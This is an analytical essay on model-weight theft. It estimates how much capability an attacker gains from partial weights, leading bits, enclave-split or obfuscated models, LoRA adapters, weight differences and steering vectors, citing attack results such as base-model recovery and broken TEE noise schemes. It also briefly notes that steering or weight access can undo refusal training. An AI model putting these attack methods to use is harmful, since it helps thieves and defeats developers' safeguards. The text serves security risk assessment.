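The single-layer experiment shows that a transplanted piece can function in a new model, but not that it brings the larger model's abilities with it. The published method transfers only the layer's query and key matrices, which make up less than half a percent of the larger model's weights, and every other part of the smaller model was already working. A thief would want the larger model's abilities, and the failure to rebuild the whole model quickly is some evidence that transferring them is difficult. The researchers suggest rebuilding layer by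 layer instead, but they carried out only part of that process.

The calculations of how long theft would take assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. This is plausible for an arbitrary part, given how much a model loses when a few crucial experts are missing, but probably too optimistic for a well-chosen half of a mixture-of-experts model.

### The leading bits of each weight

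A thief could also have only some of the bits of every weight. The first bit of an 8-bit number narrows its value to half of the possible range, while the last bit changes it by one step out of 256. The leading bits of each weight are therefore much more useful than the same number of bits chosen at random.

In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) studied small image classifiers whose weights partly leaked through a flaw in computer memory. The attacker knew the network's design and had about 8% of its training images. In the main experiment, the leak revealed the first bit of about 90% of the weights, or 11.5% of all the bits in the model. The researchers then trained a copy, keeping each weight within the range its known bit allowed.

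| Classifier | Design and images only | With the leading bits | Original | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.7 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.6 | 89.4 | 93.1 | 0.82 |
| VGG-11 | 70.9 | 79.8 | 90.0 | 0.47 |

Adding all the other leaked bits raised accuracy by only half a point for ResNet-18 but by about five points for VGG-11, a much larger network. With the leading bits of only about half the weights, the gap recovered for ResNet-18 dropped to 0.21.

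The results fit the finding that a language model can still work after compression to about 1 bit per weight, but they don't show that an attack through a memory leak would work on a language model. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, and reading their leading bits took about ten days. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would take about 2,600 years, although other leaks might be faster. Someone who copies files gets complete weights, so recovering only the leading bits matters mainly for attackers who share a machine with the model.

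### Keeping part of a model in protected hardware

Research on models that run on phones and other devices tests more directly which parts must stay secret. A company that installs its model on a customer's device can put it in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated area of the hardware that even the device's owner can't read. But a whole network can run up to 50 times slower there. Several systems therefore keep only some of the weights in the enclave and leave the rest on the ordinary graphics processor, where the owner can copy them.

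*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the hidden part of a model protects the rest. It assumes the company built its model by fine-tuning a public one. The attacker has that public model and the exposed weights, and can ask the protected model to label examples amounting to less than 1% of the original training set. The attacker fills in the hidden weights with those from the public model, then trains the result on these labels.

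The attacker has the original model if the enclave hides nothing, and only the public model and the labels if it hides everything. For ResNet-18, one of the image classifiers tested, the copies scored as follows on a test with 100 categories.

| What the enclave hides | Accuracy of the copy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6 | 1 |
| A random 20% of layers | 79.3 | 0.96 |
| Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | 78.5 | 0.95 |
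| The first four layers | 78.0 | 0.95 |
| The largest 1% of weights | 74.8 | 0.90 |
| The last layer | 70.1 | 0.83 |
| Everything | 15.4 | 0 |

Hiding the last layer worked best, but the ranking of the schemes changed with the model and dataset. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, every scheme left the attacker with copies 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as when the enclave hid everything. No choice of layers was reliably safe. For the classifier AlexNet, a defender who started at the output had to hide the entire network on two datasets, but only the layers that did 39% of the computation on two others. The researchers found no way to predict this share without running the attack.

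Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to fine-tuning the model before choosing which parts to hide. Fine-tuning on private data changes weights throughout the model, so whichever parts the company later hides, the exposed parts contain some of what the model learned. In their method, the company chooses what to hide before training. It leaves a public model unchanged and trains small private additions, which stay in the enclave. The exposed weights then contain nothing secret, and copies were on average only 1.23 times as accurate as copies made with everything hidden. The additions resemble adapters, so the method also concentrates the valuable part in a small file.

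Language models seem no easier to split. Some customers want to run a proprietary model on their own computers to keep their data private, and earlier work on small models suggested hiding only the output layer to protect such a model. Huang, Li and colleagues report in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* that this does not effectively protect large language models. In some cases, attackers can also compute the output layer from API responses. *SecureInfer* (2025) suggests that single layers are hard to isolate because language models spread meaning over many layers and attention heads that depend closely on one another, while image networks build features in a fairly orderly hierarchy.

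### Disguising the exposed weights

A company can disguise most weights instead of leaving them readable. The graphics processor multiplies the input X by the disguised weights, and the enclave corrects the result. The safest disguise would add a completely random matrix R to the weights W. The processor would compute X(W + R), and the enclave would subtract XR. But computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so using the processor would save the enclave no work.

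Practical schemes therefore use cheaper disguises. They shuffle the columns of a weight matrix, rescale them, change a small number of entries, or add a mask built from only a few directions. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that seven published schemes all fit the formula

disguised weights = (W + S + L) D Π,

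where S changes a few entries, L is the mask, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them.

Each of these operations leaves most of the structure in place. Doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points in the same direction. Moving a column elsewhere in the matrix doesn't change its direction either, and changing a few of its hundreds of entries changes it only slightly. In BERT, a small language model whose columns have 768 entries, a mask built from two directions leaves the other 766 directions untouched. Fine-tuning also changes weights only slightly, so each secret column still points almost the same way as its counterpart in the public base model. Comparing the two models therefore reveals where each column belongs and roughly how long it should be.

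The team tested this with BERT, the image model ViT and two Qwen2.5 models. The attacker saw several differently disguised versions of the same weights and had at most 1% of the task data. MNLI, used in three of these rows, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

| Model and test | Weights exposed | Older disguises combined | New disguise | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
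| ViT, image categories | 90.4 | 90.6 | 53.4 | 68.4 |
| BERT, MNLI | 84.7 | 83.7 | 35.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 84.4 | 83.4 | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 91.4 | 89.3 | 74.7 | 72.4 |

Over all ten combinations of model and task, the copies averaged 90.0% against the older disguises, compared with 91.1% for exposed weights and 62.5% for hidden ones. The copies therefore recovered 0.96 of the gap between hidden and exposed weights. The disguises do stop a naive attacker, because training directly on the disguised weights gave about 40%, worse than starting from the public model.

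The new disguise mixes rows and columns, so a disguised column no longer corresponds to a single original column. It reduced the copies to an average of 62.2%, about the same as hiding everything, and took about as long to run as the older schemes. But Zhou and colleagues tested it only against the attack they had designed for those schemes, and they don't claim it would resist an attack adapted to the new disguise.

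The failure of an earlier scheme, ArrowCloak, is a reason for caution. Its designers had broken several disguises that preserved column directions, so they added a mask to hide those directions. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that the mask had a recognizable structure because every column in a matrix used the same masking direction. Using only the public base model and the disguised weights, with no labels or further training, they rebuilt classifiers that agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

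ArrowCloak's designers also argued, without proving it, that undoing the disguise was as hard as learning with errors, a well-known problem in cryptography. They rewrote their scheme in similar notation but didn't show that anyone who could undo the disguise could also solve that problem. A stronger mask, with 512 directions instead of 64, cut agreement on a two-category test from 96% to 48%, about the level of guessing, but it requires more computation in the enclave.

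### Which models this puts at risk

Most of these attacks need the public model that the company started from. A frontier model trained from scratch has no related public model, so its exposed layers would be harder to complete. The largest language model that Zhou and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion weights, and the tasks were classification. A rebuilt model that classifies sentences correctly may still be unable to write a working program or plan an intrusion. The results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for a sensitive purpose, such as finding security flaws, and installs it on customers' machines. Even then, the attacker gains only what fine-tuning added, because the rest was already public.

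A model can be vulnerable even without a public base model. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke one scheme without using a base model. To save time, the enclave built all its supposedly random noise from a small fixed set of secret values, and this reuse exposed them. Recovering the secret values for one layer of Llama 3 8B took about six minutes, and the attack also worked at the scale of models with 405 billion weights. The attack depends on this reuse, so fresh randomness would prevent it, but would also make the scheme slower and use more memory, which the designers had been trying to avoid.

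A company can protect every layer if it accepts slower answers. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) disguises the whole model with random matrices and gives a mathematical proof that the result leaks nothing about the original weights. In tests on networks no larger than GPT-2, the disguised model took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as an unprotected one. Some recent Nvidia server processors can run a model inside protected hardware without such disguises. A developer that serves its model only from data centers with these processors can shield all the layers, but phones and laptops generally lack that option.

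## When is an adapter enough?

An adapter is much easier to steal than the model it modifies. The intruder in the earlier example, who can send out 10 GB a day, could copy an 80 MB adapter in about 12 minutes. The adapter's usefulness to the thief depends on which base model they can pair it with and how much of the capability that base model already had.

### A correction to a larger model

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices:

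W' = W + AB.

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number, such as 16. Training adjusts A and B but not W.

A matrix with d rows and k columns has d × k weights, and a rank-r adapter for it has r × (d + k). If the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, it has 16.8 million weights, and a rank-16 adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. An adapter usually changes many matrices. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) puts the total at about 40 million parameters for a rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the adapter takes up 80 MB and the model 14 GB.

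For an input x, the changed layer computes Wx + A(Bx). The second term is a correction to the first. Someone who has only A and B can't compute Wx, and they don't have meaningful inputs either, because x comes from the base model's earlier layers.

If the base model is public, anyone who has the adapter can add its update AB to the base weights W, which makes the gap recovered 1. How dangerous that is depends on what the fine-tuning added.

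### Thirteen numbers

Fine-tuning may add very little. An ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B has at least 3 million parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this with a method called TinyLoRA, which takes most of the adapter from the base model itself:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, and anyone who has W can compute them. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which different layers can share. Thirteen of these numbers take up 26 bytes, but a thief would also need the base model and the same random matrices to use them.

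With reinforcement learning, training 13 numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does better with so few numbers because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce every word of the example solutions, including words that don't matter, and 13 numbers are too few to store all of that.

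In a second experiment, the team trained the same model on harder problems and tested it on GSM8K and five more difficult sets.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of all six | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 | 0 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 | 0.66 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 | 0.87 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 1 |

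The untrained model scores 88.2 on GSM8K here but 76 in the first experiment. The two experiments used different evaluation setups, and the 88.2 comes from an earlier study. If the baseline is 88.2, the 13 numbers raised the score by less than 4 points instead of 15. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from something like the format of the answers.

A follow-up, *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), supports this suspicion. The same model scored about 91% on GSM8K before training, and training up to 16 numbers with reinforcement learning added less than half a point. This was not an exact repeat, because the training problems were harder and the numbers were shared between layers somewhat differently. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, training up to four numbers added at most 1.9 points.

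Tiny adapters helped more with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Training four numbers raised its MATH-500 score by 6.9 points, and training 256 raised it by 16.9, compared with 28.5 for an ordinary adapter with 81 million parameters. But this model could already solve many math problems. On GSM8K, it scored 65% when sampling tokens according to their probabilities and 88% when always choosing the most probable token. Training a few numbers barely changed the 88% score. In the most extreme case, training two numbers raised a small mathematics model's score from 41.5% to 68.8%, partly by stopping it from repeating itself.

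Twenty-six bytes can store about 26 letters of plain text, which is too little to hold methods for solving mathematics problems, so the base model must already have had most of the ability. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the base model has the knowledge and training changes only the style, for example by making answers longer. They also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

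Under the earlier distinction, these adapters mostly add readiness. Anyone with the base model, suitable problems and a way to check answers could train an equivalent adapter, so stealing one saves only a short training run. This evidence all comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Morris and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to other fields, such as science.

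### Adapters that store facts

An ordinary adapter has room for much more. Tan and colleagues measured how much by training adapters to memorize random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a list of 2,048. Identifying each token takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits, and a model can't predict any of it without having stored it. If a trained model gives a sequence a probability of 2^(−200), the model can encode that sequence in 200 bits, so the adapter must have stored the other 504.

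On a very small base model, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, and fine-tuning all the weights stored 3.95. Tan and colleagues also cite two estimates for whole models: 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, and about 3.6 bits of random data, from an earlier paper by Morris and others. An adapter with 10 million parameters could therefore hold

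- 10 million × 2 bits = 20 million bits, or 2.5 MB
- 10 million × 3.6 bits = 36 million bits, or 4.5 MB.

About 400,000 words of plain text take up 2.5 MB. How much an adapter stores depends on which layers it modifies as well as how many parameters it has. At the same size, adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention layers.

These figures are best read as an upper bound for an adapter trained for a practical purpose. Tan and colleagues trained theirs only to memorize, for up to 256,000 steps. The adapters were still storing slightly more at the end, so the figures are not a strict limit on what an adapter can hold. Ordinary fine-tuning may use only a tiny part of this capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with 2.2 million parameters has room for over 4 million bits. When the team taught three-digit addition to an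 adapter of that size, supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57.

The training method also determines whether an adapter learns new facts. In one test, the training data contained random codes that the model could know only by storing them. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because it rewards only answers that the model produces itself, and the model rarely or never guessed a code correctly.

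An adapter from supervised training on unpublished laboratory results could therefore give a thief information that is missing from the public base model. An adapter from reinforcement learning is more likely to improve how the model uses information it already contains. But Tan and colleagues used invented data and models with at most 1.5 billion weights. They also measured what the adapters stored, which may be more than an attacker could extract or a model could use.

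### Full weight differences

A developer can also fine-tune all of a model's weights. Subtracting the original weights W from the fine-tuned weights W' gives the weight difference, Δ = W' − W, which contains everything the fine-tuning changed. Δ has as many numbers as the model, so for a model with 70 billion weights it takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per number. Unless Δ compresses well, a thief would have to copy as much data to steal it as to steal the whole fine-tuned model.

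The difference between the fine-tuned and original weights can probably be compressed to fewer bits per number than the whole model, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. Suppose the numbers in the difference are a twentieth as large as the weights. By the coding formula given earlier, the best possible 1-bit code leaves an error of 25% of the difference's variance, which is only 0.06% of the variance of the weights. The best possible 4-bit code for the whole model would leave 0.4%. At 1 bit per number, the difference would take up 8.75 GB, less than a day's outgoing data in the earlier example.

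This estimate measures average error, which is a poor guide to ability. Losing a quarter of the variance in the weight difference could still harm what the model learned in fine-tuning. Differences from reinforcement learning may compress further. Tan and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning changed only a small part of the network, and the unchanged weights would need almost no storage.

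Weight differences matter most for companies that build proprietary models on open-weight bases, as Mistral did with its leaked model. A thief would need only the difference between the model's weights and the base's, since that difference contains everything the company added.

### Moving an adapter to a different base

A thief may lack the right base model but have a closely related one, such as an earlier public version. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested this case with two versions of Llama 8B. They subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.1 base from those of Llama 3.1 Instruct, the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and added the difference to the older Llama 3.0 base without further training.

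| Test | Llama 3.0 base | With the 3.1 difference | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 34.5 | 76.6 | 80.5 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 82.8 | 86.5 | 0.88 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17.3 | 44.7 | 50.3 | 0.83 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.7 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 0.53 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 22.3 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 0.40 |

Mathematics and instruction-following transferred better than knowledge, although the knowledge gaps are small enough for noise to matter. Transfer also worked in the opposite direction. With the 3.0 difference, the Llama 3.1 base scored 79.8 on GSM8K and 29.9 on MATH. The MATH score is well below that of Llama 3.1 Instruct, but both scores are close to the 81.1 and 28.8 of Llama 3.0 Instruct, the model the difference came from.

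The model that receives the weight difference has to be very similar to the one it came from. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned several checkpoints from a single training run of OLMo 2 7B and swapped the resulting weight differences between them. The final checkpoint scored 65.5 on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Adding the difference from a checkpoint shortly before it raised the score to 77.1, slightly more than fine-tuning the final checkpoint directly (75.5). Adding the difference from a much earlier checkpoint lowered the score to 19.6. Further fine-tuning then raised it to 78.6, but this required the original fine-tuning data, and someone with that data could get most of the improvement without stealing the difference.

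Moving an adapter to an unrelated model takes more work. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the main directions of the two base models' weights and converts the adapter to match. The paper reports strong transfer among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without training data or retraining.

*GRAFT* (2026) describes two alternatives. Trans-LoRA has the original model and its adapter generate examples, then trains a new adapter on them. LoRA-X converts an adapter directly, but only if its developer trained it in a restricted form from the start. *GRAFT* starts with the old adapter and trains it further on data for the new task.

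Developers want methods that move an adapter to a new base model so they can keep their adapters when they replace the old one. These methods are less useful to a thief, because Cross-LoRA and Trans-LoRA both use the original base model and don't work if it is secret. A thief who has the original model can already run the adapter, and would move it only to benefit from a newer and stronger model.

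### Recovering a secret base

If the base model is secret and the thief has no closely related model, the adapter reveals little. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many images a developer had used to train an adapter for an image generator. For sets of one to six images, the estimates were off by 0.36 images on average. Smaller sets left larger numbers in the adapter, probably because the model overfits to them faster. Even this method needs the base model, to train other adapters for comparison.

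The base may not stay secret, however, if its developer publishes several models made from it. Developers often merge an adapter, AB, into the base, W, and release only the sum, W' = W + AB. One such sum doesn't reveal W, but *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that several together can.

Their method looks for a single matrix from which every published matrix differs by a low-rank correction:

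1. Average the published matrices to get a first guess at the base.
2. Subtract the guess from each published matrix, and keep only the best rank-r approximation of what remains. This is an estimate of that model's adapter.
3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its published matrix, and average the results to get a better guess at the base.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

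The method treats each layer separately and needs no training data. The researchers tested it on public models, so they could compare the results with the true base. The table gives the average base-10 logarithm of the squared error per weight.

| Base model | Fine-tuned models used | Error of a single fine-tuned model | Error of the recovered base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classifier) | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
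| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generator) | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on example answers | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on preferred answers | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

A value of −16.5 means that each weight is typically off by about 6 billionths, far less than ordinary 16-bit rounding would cause. The recovered Mistral model also wrote almost the same text as the original. Recovery took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors.

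The method works only if the fine-tuned models share a base and their developers used LoRA. The attacker doesn't need to know the rank. Subtracting one published matrix from another cancels the base, and the rank of the difference is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. Horwitz and colleagues used this to work out each adapter's rank, correctly in hundreds of combinations. Subtraction also reveals when a model has a different base, because the difference then has full rank. The method doesn't cover models whose developers fine-tuned all the weights, which the researchers expect to be the hardest case. They knew of no defense. Rounding the published models to 4 bits would probably prevent exact recovery of the base, but an approximate base might still work.

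An attacker who can do this already has several complete, working models. They gain the model as it was before any fine-tuning, including training to refuse harmful requests. That may add little, because people who have a model's weights can often reverse such training. The greater risk is to a developer who publishes some merged models and keeps another adapter private, trusting that nobody can use it without the base. Someone who steals that adapter could recover the base from the published models and combine the two. Adding the adapter directly to one of the published models might also work, given how well weight differences transferred between versions of Llama.

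## What does a steering vector add?

Unlike an adapter, a steering vector changes a model's activations rather than its weights. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token at each layer as a list of 4,096 numbers, so a vector for one layer takes up 8 KB at 16 bits per number. The intruder who can send out 10 GB a day could copy the vector in less than a tenth of a second, so the risk depends on what they could do with it.

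### Computing or training a vector

The usual method subtracts one average from another:

v = mean activation on texts that show a behavior − mean activation on texts that don't.

Both averages come from the same layer. When the model runs, the program replaces that layer's output h with h + cv, where v is the steering vector and c sets its strength.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three cautious answers give (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), which average to (4, 2). Three reckless answers give (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3), which average to (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 0). The second number varied from answer to answer, perhaps with the topic, but its average was the same in both groups, so it cancels out. Adding the vector to a new activation of (1, 5) gives (4, 5), which moves the activation toward caution without changing the second number.

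In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used this method for traits such as humor and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). They needed about 100 responses per trait and discarded any that were incoherent or didn't show the trait.

Researchers can also train a vector, which is useful when they can check whether an answer is right but can't easily collect examples of the behavior that leads to it. When they use reinforcement learning, the vector starts as all zeros and the model attempts each problem several times. The training program then adjusts the vector to make attempts more likely if they scored above the average for that problem.

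In both cases the complement is a compatible model whose activations the holder can change. The model usually has to be closely related to the one the vector came from because, as with adapters, matching dimensions aren't enough. Ordinary API customers can't use a stolen vector because they have no access to the activations.

### How much one vector recovers

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time and compared the results with training all the weights. The scores are averages over six sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the best layer for each model, which slightly overstates the method's performance because the layer was chosen using the test scores.

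| Model | Choice of tokens | Before training | One vector | All weights trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampled | 14.3 | 40.1 | 43.8 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Most probable | 24.8 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Sampled | 11.7 | 24.7 | 26.4 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Most probable | 21.5 | 26.6 | 28.4 | 0.74 |

The rows where the model always chooses the most probable token are the fairer comparison, because anyone can turn off sampling. That change alone raised the untrained Llama model's score by 9.8 points, two thirds of what full training added when the model sampled. One steering vector still recovered most of the remaining gain from training.

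Some of that gain comes from making the answer more likely to open with a certain word. A vector at the last layer can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, because no later layer processes it. In the Qwen model, such a vector closed half the gap when sampling, mostly by making the answer more likely to begin with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt, the untrained model gained 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of what the last-layer vector had added. For Llama, the favored opening was "Step", and the effect was weaker. Vectors at middle layers produce larger gains, and nobody has fully explained how they work.

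### Moving a vector to another model

The same paper transferred vectors between models of the same size and family, this time with one vector at every layer. A score of 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as vectors trained on the receiving model.

| Models | From base to instruction-tuned | From instruction-tuned to base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
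| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Across all 14 pairs, which also included Qwen's mathematics models, the median was about a third. In the worst case, the borrowed vectors lowered the receiving model's score. Vectors trained on a base model transferred best, so a vector trained on a public base model may also work on a company's private version of it.

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got larger gains by making a model reflect less. They computed a direction for reflection, such as stopping to recheck a result, from 100 mathematics problems and subtracted it. The vector came from the first model in the table, and the other two share its architecture.

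| Model (1.5 billion weights) | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | Words before | Words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 60.8 | 78.4 | 1,547 | 1,008 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 66.2 | 81.6 | 1,660 | 1,147 |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 72.6 | 81.2 | 1,323 | 1,016 |

The models probably scored higher because they finished more of their answers. Each answer could have at most 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the first model scored 18.2 without the vector, so running out of tokens clearly lowers its score a lot. A higher limit might have helped as much as the vector did. Asking the first model to reflect less, without the vector, raised its score to 67.2.

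Steering vectors don't move as easily between models of different sizes, because the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions. A translation step, usually a linear map, has to convert the vector. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), language-steering vectors moved from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B reached 1% accuracy for Bulgarian and 2% for Czech, while the smaller model's own vectors reached 31% and 42%. More common languages transferred better.

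The text used to fit the map may explain some of these failures. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) fitted maps between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion weights. One direction it moved ranks candidate answers by correctness, and only reads activations without changing them. Maps fitted on ordinary questions recovered 16% of the benefit of the receiving model's own direction on one test and 77% on another. Adding unlabeled questions with candidate answers raised these figures to 88% and 98%. But fitting a map requires running both models on the same text, so a thief who has the vector but not its original model can't do it.

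### A skill or a switch?

A steering vector that raises a model's score might contain a skill the model lacks, or it might switch on a skill the model already has. Researchers could test this most clearly on models whose training they control. If adding a vector gave a skill to a model that had never been trained on the subject, the skill would have to be in the vector. A vector that restored an ability researchers had deliberately locked would only need to switch that ability back on.

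*Activation Flow* (2026) steers locked models by shifting their activations. A shift made for one multiple-choice question generally didn't work on new ones, so the method fits a single shift to several questions at once. A shift that works on only one question may contain little more than that question's answer, so a test for skill has to use new questions.

The evidence from ordinary models mostly suggests that a steering vector switches on an ability the model already has. Neither the word "To" nor an instruction to reflect less contains any mathematics, so most of the ability must already be in the model, as with the 13-number adapters. But researchers sometimes assume this instead of testing it. In an earlier paper, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained one vector per layer and came close to full fine-tuning in most of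 their comparisons. They took this as evidence that the skill was already present, but their working assumption was that a vector can only amplify what a model contains, which is the point in dispute.

Their baselines also make the vectors look more powerful than they are. Steering raised the untrained Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K from 1.1 to 70.4. But the older Llama 3.0 base scored 55.6 on the same test in Lin and colleagues' experiments, so the 1.1 probably reflects failure to give answers in the required format more than inability to solve the problems.

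A steering vector also needs a model that can already produce the behavior it triggers. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They ran the base model Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model fine-tuned from it on the same texts, and computed a vector from each. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack more, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to use a signal that was already there, and the vector supplied only the signal. The study compared only one pair of models, and it measured how often words like "wait" appeared, not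 whether the answers improved.

How the reasoning model was trained seems to matter a great deal. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained vectors for 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step and used them to steer a base model. The reasoning model ran alongside the base model and determined which vector to apply and when. These are the MATH-500 results for three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B.

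| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Base with vectors | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 0.60 |
| QwQ-32B | Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 0.14 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Another model's worked solutions | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 0.15 |

Across all tests and model sizes, steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for models trained on worked solutions, but this matches its table only if QwQ is included; without it, the average is about 8%. Random vectors of the same size made the base model worse, so the gains depend on the steering vectors' directions.

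Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while training on another model's solutions teaches it new ones. This agrees with the finding that adapters store more information from supervised training. But they acknowledge that their method may be worse at finding the right vectors for models trained on another model's solutions. Much of the result also depended on the reasoning model choosing the vectors. When a program picked them at random, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two pairs of models tested. A thief with only the vectors and the base model would get a result closer to the lower figure.

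These experiments measured mathematical ability, not dangerous capabilities. If dangerous skills work the same way, a vector can't make a weak model dangerous, but it could make a capable model's abilities easier to use. Steering can also weaken a model's trained refusals.

### Can a vector add facts?

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They gave a real city a code name, such as "City 12345", and trained a vector for Gemma 3 12B on the distances and directions from that city to others. They then added the vector wherever the code name appeared. With the vector, the model could name the city and answer other questions about it at least as well as it could with an adapter trained on the same data.

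The vector added one fact, which was the city the code name stood for. Picking one city out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits. Everything else in the model's output about the city came from its own weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector steers the activations toward a concept the base model already has. They also found that some adapters do nearly the same thing, adding almost the same direction to every token, even in text unrelated to the task, such as text about the Battle of Trafalgar.

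Steering vectors seem to add little knowledge, but their size doesn't explain why. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) stored up to 1,568 tokens of text in one trained vector, and a language model could reproduce the text from it. But that vector takes the place of a word at the model's input, and reproducing a text is easier than using it to answer new questions. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) describes several failed attempts to insert facts into a model's internal activations, including a trained system that worked for every fact it had trained on but for none of the others.

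No experiment described here shows a steering vector giving a model a body of facts it lacked. An adapter is therefore probably the greater risk when the knowledge is unpublished.

### Why keeping a vector secret protects little

Someone who has the weights can run the model, record its activations and compute a new vector. For a common trait, this takes about 100 responses and no training. Zhuang and colleagues checked 541 places where the model seemed to reflect by having it continue from each one ten times, and kept 36 of them. The check was the most laborious step in their method, but it required only 5,410 short continuations.

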